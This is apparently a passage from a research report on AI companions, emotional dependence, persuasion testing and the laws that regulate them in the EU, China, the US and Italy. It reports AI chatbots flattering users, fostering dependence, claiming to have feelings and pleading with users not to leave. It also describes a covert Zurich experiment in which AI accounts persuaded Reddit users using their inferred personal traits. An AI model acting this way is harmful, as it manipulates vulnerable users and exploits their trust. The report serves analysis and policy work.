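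The 2026 report gives no passing mark for emotional reliance, so it is also unclear what a bad score would lead to. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said what it would do if a model scored too high on persuasion. On a related test of conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%, significantly worse than the 96.7% scored by the version it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, explaining that it had not seen undesirable replies increase in experiments with live users and would keep monitoring the results. In the same report, OpenAI rates the model for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for persuasion.

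OpenAI has stricter rules for users it believes are under 18. With them, the model should not engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for this age group, including emotional reliance. It also states that, for users of every age, the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships".

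## From bot disclosure to laws on emotional dependence, 2018 to 2026

In September 2018, California's governor signed the first American law on using bots to influence people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri* (2018) summarises it as a duty to disclose bots used to sell goods or win votes. The law took effect in July 2019.

The wording is narrower than that summary. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that a person breaks the law only by intending to mislead somebody about a bot's "artificial identity", in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The intent claim is therefore part of the offence, which requires a human who means to deceive. The law also does not protect someone who talks every night to a chatbot that is disclosed as one, such as Replika, whose slogan calls it an AI.

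### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. The 2021 draft banned manipulation only if it used subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or exploited someone's age or disability. It probably would not have covered an AI companion that makes users feel guilty for leaving, because the companion does this openly.

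The final ban, in Article 5, is wider. It adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and applies when distorting someone's behaviour is either the objective or the effect, which partly abandons the intent claim. But the technique must also impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. These conditions fit scams well, but they fit emotional dependence badly because it can build up over hundreds of evenings without any single identifiable decision. The Act also bans exploiting people's social or economic situation, but it doesn't mention loneliness.

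*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, includes practical tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concludes that Article 5 is of limited use against AI companions, partly because nobody can be certain which practices count as manipulative.

The EU AI Act's limits on emotion recognition do not cover a chatbot that infers from typed words that a user is miserable. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but it defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice.

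That leaves the disclosure duty in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports that companion chatbots had counted as a "low-risk" use of AI, with only this basic transparency duty. In May 2026, the European Parliament's researchers Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote that the EU still had no specific legal framework for AI companions.

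### Does it help to know that it is a machine?

Disclosure rules assume that people who know they are talking to a machine will discount its arguments and hold back their feelings. Fraser and colleagues explain the appeal of these rules. If people become attached to a chatbot because they mistake it for a human, correcting the mistake should end the attachment, and doing so takes very little effort.

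An early experiment seemed to support disclosure. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a chatbot from charity conversations that Wang and colleagues had collected in 2019. The chatbot asked 790 people to give some of their $2 pay to Save the Children. Some participants saw the name "Jessie" and others saw "Jessie [bot]". People who believed Jessie was human were more likely to donate and rated Jessie as warmer, more sincere and more competent.

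But the researchers could assign only the name participants saw, not whether they believed Jessie was human. A smooth conversation may have made a participant more inclined both to take the program for a human and to donate. People who saw the plain name and realised that Jessie was a bot were the least likely to donate, so hiding a bot can also backfire.

Later experiments assigned the label at random and found that it made little difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI model had written the messages, some were told that a human expert had, and some were not told who wrote them. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, whatever the label.

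*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a label modelled on Article 50 in live conversations, a week before the rule took effect. Without a label, the chatbot moved people 12.6 points towards the policy it was arguing for, compared with 13.1 points when a prominent label appeared before and during the conversation. The experiment was large enough to rule out a reduction of more than 3.7 points. When the label also disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

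The label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew this, including the group that saw no label, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing one. Participants did not know what the chatbot was trying to do. The study suggests borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advert to name its sponsor.

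This may also explain why Shi's results look different. In 2020 a person could wonder whether Jessie was human, and a label settled the question. A disclosure rule still makes sense where people would otherwise be deceived, as in a fraudulent phone call, though a fraudster is unlikely to obey it.

Disclosing intent would be harder for a companion chatbot than for a campaign, which knows what policy it is promoting. A company whose chatbot learned to flatter users from their ratings may never have instructed it to, and so may have no intent to disclose. People might also get used to a notice they see every day, which can't be observed in a single conversation.

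The evidence on attachment is less direct. A machine label makes people feel slightly less comforted, but participants in the month-long trials knew they were talking to AI and some became attached anyway. Fraser and colleagues point out that some users deliberately treat a chatbot as human because they enjoy it more that way, and these users already know what a reminder would tell them. None of these studies compared people who received regular reminders for weeks with people who did not, so reminders could still help some users a little.

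### Italy's order against Replika

The first regulator to act against a companion chatbot used privacy law. When Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, it warned that an app that influences people's moods could increase the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It evidently thought a machine could affect them, but its powers concerned data, so its formal complaints were that the company had no valid legal basis for using children's data and no proper age check.

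In 2025 the authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million on similar grounds. Malay Mail (2026) still described Italy in June 2026 as having barred Replika over data protection and age limits. Neither the ban nor the fine set a standard for how a companion should treat an adult who depends on it. A company could have fixed its data protection paperwork and age checks and kept offering adults the same relationship.

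### From disclosure to the design of relationships

Lawmakers turned their attention to companion chatbots in 2025, after teenagers' deaths and the lawsuits that followed. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on them. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares these laws, and the table shows them alongside newer ones.

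| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who it protects | Main rule about relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | In force | All users | Regular notices that the chatbot is not human |
| California, SB 243 | In force | All users, with extra rules for minors | Disclosure where someone could be misled, and for minors |
| Ten other states | Hawaii's in force, nine due in 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors in all but Rhode Island | Disclosure, and often limits on fostering dependence in minors |
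| New York, October 2026 | Signed, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | A ban on "unsafe" features, including flattery and claims to have emotions |
| China, Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | A ban on inducing emotional dependence |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Minors | A ban on simulated relationships likely to create dependence |

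New York's 2025 law requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. That law, SB 243 and the other ten state laws also require companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. This duty addresses the harms alleged in the lawsuits better than a notice does, because it applies when a user is in danger, even if they already know they are talking to a machine.

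SB 243 also requires companies to report each year on how often they referred users to crisis services, and it lets people harmed by a violation sue. Fraser and colleagues read the law as covering ChatGPT, because it exempts only chatbots "used only for" purposes such as customer service or technical help. New York's law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" such work, so it is unclear whether it covers ChatGPT. In Kirk and colleagues' British survey, most people who sought company from AI had used a general assistant, so a law limited to companion apps would miss most of them.

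Most of the twelve laws go further for minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, they generally require reasonable measures against features that keep children talking, such as points and rewards, and against emotional manipulation and dependence. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, even if no one intends the harm. A strict reading could rule out almost every chatbot, because a determined teenager can get a language model to do many things.

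New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, regulates how companion chatbots behave toward children. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a companion may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it has emotions, opinions or a real relationship with the child. The state's attorney general can seek damages or have the chatbot shut down. In September, California instead required developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

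### China's rules and the EU's proposal

China has the broadest ban because it also protects adults. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not emotionally manipulate people into making unreasonable decisions against their own interests, or offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

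When a user wants to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This rule would outlaw the appeals that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when GPT-4o said goodbye to companion apps. The service must also send a reminder after every two hours of continuous use to any user who shows signs of dependence. If a user's life seems to be in danger, the company must contact a guardian or emergency contact.

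The same rules also forbid content that violates "socialist core values", so conversations with a companion are subject to political censorship. A company whose violation harms someone's life or health faces only a small fine, up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although in serious cases the authorities can also order it to stop the service. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that the rules took effect on 15 July, twelve years after Microsoft released XiaoIce in China. It is too early to know what officials will count as excessive catering.

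The EU's proposal is limited to minors but covers general assistants as well as companions. According to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require companies to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Companies would have to assess the risk before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring it afterwards. In Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026), the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

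The proposal would also stop a chatbot from using what a child told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. That exception would let a chatbot take into account suicidal thoughts a child disclosed the night before. But memory may be the wrong thing to restrict. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory barely increased adults' attachment over four weeks, while a warm manner increased it considerably. Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address training, when a model can learn that manner.

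Every law of this kind has to separate dependence from ordinary attachment. A child may come back to a chatbot because it helps, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, which studies data protection, told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

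Lawmakers can avoid this difficulty by regulating sexual content, which is easier to define. Britain's government has planned to keep under-18s away from "romantic companion" chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* objects that "sexual content was never the core of the harm", because a chatbot without any sexual content can still encourage dependence by being sycophantic and claiming to have feelings. The criticism is fair about dependence, but there are other good reasons to keep sexual chatbots away from children.

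### Laws that reserve therapy for people

Illinois went further than disclosure in August 2025 and reserved therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it detect clients' emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with them. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight states with separate laws on mental health chatbots, including Nevada, Utah, Delaware and Vermont. These laws differ a good deal, and Utah's, for example, lets the chatbots operate under rules on disclosure and users' data.

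The Illinois law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. Someone could support that purpose without believing that machines lack empathy. A therapist who harms a patient can lose a licence, and there is no equivalent penalty for a chatbot. People had also reported chatbots giving dangerous advice to users in distress.

The Illinois law applies regardless of how well a program performs. Five months before it took effect, the Therabot trial reported that patients improved more than people on a waiting list. That trial was too small to justify replacing therapists, but a program that matched therapists in ten large trials would still be forbidden to treat anyone by itself. A rule based only on evidence of harm would let a company show that its product was safe, as drug laws do.

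The law also exempts peer support and religious counselling, so an untrained person can comfort someone in ways that would be illegal for a tested program offering therapy. This result is close to Weizenbaum's 1976 position that a computer "ought not" to do this work, however well it does it. However, the exemptions may only reflect a reluctance to regulate churches and support groups, and the law's stated purpose does not mention the authenticity claim.

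A law about therapy also carries a practical risk, because it applies to a chatbot offered as treatment but much less clearly to a general assistant that people confide in. A careful developer may stay out of Illinois, and the people it would have treated there may talk to ChatGPT instead.

### Free speech, age checks and lost benefits

American chatbot companies have argued that the First Amendment protects their chatbots' output because users have a right to receive it. In May 2025 the judge in the Setzer case declined, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and the companies settled before a higher court could decide. A duty to disclose a plain fact is probably the easiest of these rules to defend. A rule about how someone leaves a conversation is probably also easier to defend, because it mostly concerns design. New York's ban on flattery and on claims to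 have opinions will be harder to defend because it depends on what the messages say. The two rules that are easier to defend include the one with the weakest evidence behind it.

The second objection concerns privacy, because a company has to know which users are children to treat them differently. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age checks for everyone force companies to collect more personal data. Ambrose instead proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on a device, which apps would have to read. This is better for privacy, but it wouldn't protect a child whose parents never set the flag.

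Most of the state companion laws avoid the problem, as Tobey and colleagues explain, because their extra rules for minors apply only if the company knows or should know that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make some effort to estimate users' ages. The KIDS Act goes further on social media, which it would ban for children under 13, according to Euronews' *EU Kids act* (2026). Platforms can hardly enforce that ban without checking ages. Fraser and colleagues reply that age limits do less damage for chatbots than for social media, because children could still use versions with adequate safeguards.

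Ambrose also objects to blanket bans, time limits and the language of addiction, arguing that they cut children off from useful tools. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states that year, so companies may also spend their effort complying with conflicting rules. The objection to the language of addiction has some support, since the month-long trials found attachment without measurable harm to people's social lives. But those trials studied adults, and they don't show how chatbots affect a lonely fourteen-year-old over a year.

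Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that companies will not solve the problem voluntarily, because one that builds a less addictive companion loses users to its rivals. That is plausible but not certain, since Kirk's participants found the warmest chatbot off-putting, and pleas not to leave made people more inclined to quit an app. Still, companies can profit from much dependence before users tire of it, and a common minimum standard would at least remove the excuse that a competitor would do worse.

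Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect, as Replika's users found in 2023. Fraser and colleagues therefore want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice. China's rules already require companies to give advance notice, where possible, when they close a companion service.

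## Competing explanations for the delay

By the end of 2026, companies had tested for all three risks and lawmakers had written rules that touched on each, but work on emotional dependence took much longer to start. The table gives the earliest clear example of each step. Earlier examples may exist, especially of tests, which companies often keep private.

| Step | Manipulation | Emotional dependence | Social engineering |
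|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1998: Fogg, on a slot machine that keeps people gambling | 1976: Weizenbaum, on ELIZA's users | 1998: Fogg, on a deceptive installation program; 2018: Brundage and colleagues, on AI fraud |
| First widely used conversational system | 2022: ChatGPT | 2014: XiaoIce | 2022: ChatGPT |
| First controlled evidence | 1996: the desert survival task, with a scripted program; 2025: a language model steering people to wrong quiz answers | Early 2000s: the exercise coach Laura (attachment only); 2025: month-long trials | 2024: phishing emails to 101 volunteers |
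| First company test | 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI, on persuasion | 2025: OpenAI, on emotional reliance | 2024: OpenAI, with another model as the victim |
| First law | 2018: California, on bots that hide what they are | 2025: New York, on companion chatbots | 2018: the same California law, if the aim is a sale |

Companies first tested for manipulation and social engineering about two years after ChatGPT's release, but for emotional dependence eleven years after XiaoIce's release in 2014. The comparison depends on the starting date, because XiaoIce could flatter people too, and counting from its release would make the delay for manipulation ten years.

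If the capability claim caused the delay, it should have held back work on all three risks until experiments showed it was wrong. The dates of the persuasion tests fit this explanation, but they fit equally well if researchers were only waiting for better machines. The dates for emotional dependence fit less well, because XiaoIce's users had shown by 2018 that people bond with software, yet the first company test came seven years later.

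### How much attention each risk received

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. It sorted them by purpose into broad safety (53), social bias (33), single specific dangers (25), moral and social values (23) and other purposes (10). There was no category for persuasion or emotional harm, although at least one dataset tested for sycophancy. Röttger and colleagues also warned that the growing number of tests built to trick models into misbehaving do not capture the risks to vulnerable users with no bad intentions.

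Ifländer and colleagues cite this review as evidence that safety datasets give little coverage to emotional harms. They are probably right, but Röttger and colleagues did not count emotional harms, so this is Ifländer and colleagues' own interpretation. The review also left out both experiments on people and companies' private tests. A dataset of prompts is a poor way to study dependence in any case, since it can only show what a model writes.

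*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) counts how often published lists of AI risks mention each danger. The March 2026 version covers 74 documents. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of them, cyberattacks and weapons in 60%, and disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale in 51%. Fraud and targeted manipulation appear in 37%, and overreliance, which includes emotional dependence, in 33%. The typical document covers 8 of the 24 types of risk, so a type that appears in a third of documents gets about average attention.

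The figure for emotional dependence alone must be lower, because "overreliance" also covers trusting a chatbot too much in a medical emergency. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses the same category. One expert who listed overreliance as a top concern worried about societies handing over decisions in health care, education and government, which has little to do with attachment. On the other hand, Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single kind of risk, so they would not have counted a paper only about companion chatbots. Their figures also measure how many documents mention a risk, not how much work anyone did on it.

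The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects that the 2025 edition had covered, including bias, privacy and copyright. It kept influence and manipulation and gave the subject seven pages, as many as it gave each to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and risks to human autonomy. Manipulation was clearly no longer a neglected subject by early 2026, though Ifländer and colleagues complain that the 2025 edition treated emotional harms as peripheral.

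### Weak technology before 2022

If the delay occurred simply because machines were too weak before about 2022, research on every danger of language models should be rare before then and common afterwards. The publication dates of the 144 safety datasets fit this pattern, since researchers published only 9 by the end of 2020 and 102 in 2023 and 2024. Nearly all safety testing of language models came late, so the delay in research on persuasion needs no special explanation.

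Weak technology also influenced which dangers researchers tested first. Of the 25 datasets published by 2021, 14 tested for social bias. Researchers could test even a poor model for bias by having it complete sentences about women and men. Testing for persuasion was harder because it required a model that could sustain an argument and people willing to listen.

This explains the dates of company tests on manipulation and social engineering well. It doesn't explain the delay over emotional dependence, because XiaoIce was already popular by 2018. It also doesn't explain why so few people followed up the Stanford experiments on flattery and favours, which needed only a script.

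### Doubts that anyone can persuade people

Some researchers doubted that machines would persuade people because they doubted that people could persuade each other. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argued that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They found an average effect of zero both in 40 existing field experiments and in nine new ones they ran, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold.

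There were exceptions. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* describes how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling and intuition.

Anyone who knew this research in 2021 had good reason to doubt that a chatbot could swing an election, and just as much reason to doubt that a volunteer canvasser could. Barnes is on record as having these doubts, which are different from the capability claim.

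These doubts could have delayed work on political manipulation, but not on fraud or dependence on chatbots. Fraud needs only a few victims, and people can become dependent on a chatbot that never changes their opinions. The doubts also apply best to general elections, in which most voters already have a party. In later trials, chatbots changed Americans' views of presidential candidates much less than their views of policies, so evidence about candidates was a poor guide to persuasion in general.

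### More urgent risks

A researcher who ranks risks by how many people they could kill will put engineered viruses far above lonely people becoming dependent on chatbots. If such rankings caused the delay, we would expect safety researchers to have worked on persuasion where it could contribute to a catastrophe and left emotional dependence to others.

The documents that Slattery and colleagues classified show this pattern. By their classification, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, covers influence at scale but not overreliance. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, counts persuasion and manipulation among AI's dangerous capabilities but also omits overreliance.

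OpenAI's first safety framework followed the same order, covering persuasion but not dependence. OpenAI later removed persuasion from the framework under criteria that required, among other things, that a risk be very severe. Barnes also wrote that other risks looked worse. Written reasons like these are stronger evidence of why the delay happened than matching dates are.

But this ranking could only have influenced people who worked on catastrophic risks. Psychologists, researchers in human-computer interaction and consumer protection officials could have studied XiaoIce or Replika in 2018, and they had no reason to wait for safety researchers to finish their work on engineered viruses.

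### Profit and private data

Companies that earn money when people keep talking to their AI systems have a reason not to look for dependence, and they hold the conversations that would reveal it. If this caused the delay, we would expect company staff to have noticed dependence first, and outsiders to have needed an accident or a company's help to study it.

The evidence roughly fits this explanation. XiaoIce's engineers warned early that users might become addicted. Public complaints from Replika's users allowed De Freitas and colleagues to study what happens when people lose an AI companion. Moore and colleagues had to ask people who had been through a crisis for their chat logs. OpenAI helped run the largest trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects, and only OpenAI could estimate how many of its users seemed too attached.

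A company that doesn't sell companionship can more easily adopt strict rules against emotional attachment to AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes an ethics policy from SAP, a German business-software company, under which AI systems should not encourage "end-users' affection and/or empathy". This rule probably has very little effect on SAP's business, but the makers of Replika could not adopt it without giving up their product.

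The evidence on motives is circumstantial because no company has admitted that it avoided the subject to protect its revenue. Researchers could also do some studies without company data. Kirk and colleagues recruited their own participants and altered a model themselves, and Bickmore and Picard had earlier built their own exercise coach. The lack of company data helps explain why nobody knew how common dependence was, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody ran a trial. Profit does little to explain the delay on social engineering, since AI companies don't make their money from fraud.

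### Ethics review and the Zurich experiment

Ethics committees would be right to hesitate over a study that might make suicidal people dependent on a chatbot. If such hesitation caused the delay, we would expect researchers to have run trials on the general public and studied vulnerable people only by observing them.

Since 2025, month-long trials have recruited ordinary adults, while Moore and colleagues have collected logs from people who had already come to harm. This explains why there is so little trial evidence on the worst cases, but not why the trials on ordinary adults came so long after the trial with Laura.

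Field experiments on persuasion raise a different problem, because people can respond differently if they know about the experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this by not telling participants. According to The Decoder, they ran AI accounts for four months on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had also used for its tests, and posted 1,783 comments. Some comments responded only to what a person had posted, while others also used the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts.

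When the experiment became public in April 2025, critics objected that the forum's users had not given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had told the researchers the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Reddit said it would take legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

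The Zurich study went ahead, so it doesn't show that ethics committees blocked this research. It also happened too late to explain any delay before 2025. It may slow later work, though, because the university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before an experiment begins, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The field also lost some useful evidence, because these users had come to the forum on their own, whereas most persuasion trials pay people to listen.

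### Research fields that worked apart

The researchers who knew most about attachment to machines did not build language models or set safety priorities. If this separation caused the delay, researchers would be expected to keep rediscovering old results, and several did. AI researchers began studying sycophancy about 25 years after Fogg and Nass had tested flattery by a computer. In 2025 the head of the Therabot trial was still surprised that patients treated software almost as a friend.

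Ifländer and colleagues describe research on emotional harms as "fragmented across research communities", and other researchers were still combining it at the end of 2026. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, published in November 2026, draws on work in human-computer interaction, psychology, communication and related fields to compile a single list of 14 behaviours that indicate emotional overreliance on a companion chatbot. The behaviours concern how someone relates to the AI, whether it replaces other people, and how upset the person is when the relationship is disrupted. Turkle had written about the replacement of people in 2011, and De Freitas and colleagues had measured the distress in 2024.

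The fields had some contact with each other. DeepMind's 2021 list of the risks of language models included a group of risks from how people interact with conversational systems. That list is the most cited document in Slattery and colleagues' database, with 1,106 citations by November 2025, so AI researchers could easily have known about these risks after 2021.

Lawmakers had also heard of at least part of the risk. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that overreliance appeared in 27% of US state committee reports on AI, close to the 32% of relevant papers on human-computer interaction. However, the state reports covered overreliance in decision-making, so they may have little bearing on attachment. The separation between fields can explain why researchers repeated old work, but it is a weaker explanation for inaction after a widely read paper had listed the risk.

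### Has a chatbot met Barnes's companion threshold?

In 2021, Barnes set a high threshold for a persuasive companion. After some months with a chatbot tailored to them, about half of people would have to bond with it and let it influence their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would. Researchers who gave persuasion a low priority in 2021 would look more mistaken if chatbots had clearly passed this threshold by 2026.

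Some people have formed the bond. Replika users in one survey felt closer to it than to a close friend, but they had chosen the app and kept using it. Kirk and colleagues assigned chatbots to people who had not sought one out. After four weeks, people with warm versions rated their wish for AI companionship only 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with cold ones. That falls far short of showing that half of them had bonded with the chatbot. But the chatbot was not tailored to each person, and four weeks is shorter than the months Barnes had in mind, so the trial doesn't rule out reaching the threshold.

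There is even less evidence about opinions. Hidden persuasion had little effect in Kalla's eight-week trial, but that chatbot did not try to form a bond. Nobody has measured how much people adopt the opinions of a companion they are attached to. Such a study would be hard to justify to an ethics committee, because the researchers would have to encourage participants to become attached and then exploit that attachment.

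Nobody has shown that a chatbot meets the threshold, and the doubts Barnes and others had in 2021 about persuasive companions were reasonable. But those doubts were not a good reason to neglect emotional dependence, which does not require any influence over opinions.

### Did anyone give the belief as a reason?

No researcher, funder or official is known to have cited the belief as a reason for not working on any of the three risks.

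None of the closest examples shows someone dismissing a risk because they believed machines could not empathize or persuade. Weizenbaum thought in 1967 that machine therapy was a long way off, but he later warned about attachment. Frey and Osborne called persuasion a bottleneck to automation, but they were forecasting effects on jobs. Amodei and colleagues played down the harm from systems that only make recommendations, but did not argue that machines cannot persuade. XiaoIce's engineers believed it could never replace a human companion, and warned about addiction anyway.

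By contrast, Barnes, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave other reasons in writing. But they had thought about machine persuasion more than most, and may not represent other fields.

The lack of a statement doesn't settle whether the belief contributed to the delay, because people seldom record why they did not study something. The belief could also have had its effect earlier, when students chose their subjects or researchers decided which proposals were worth writing. If it did leave a record, that record is most likely in funders' rejection letters and reviewers' reports on studies of XiaoIce, Replika and similar systems between 2014 and 2022, but funders and journals rarely publish these documents.
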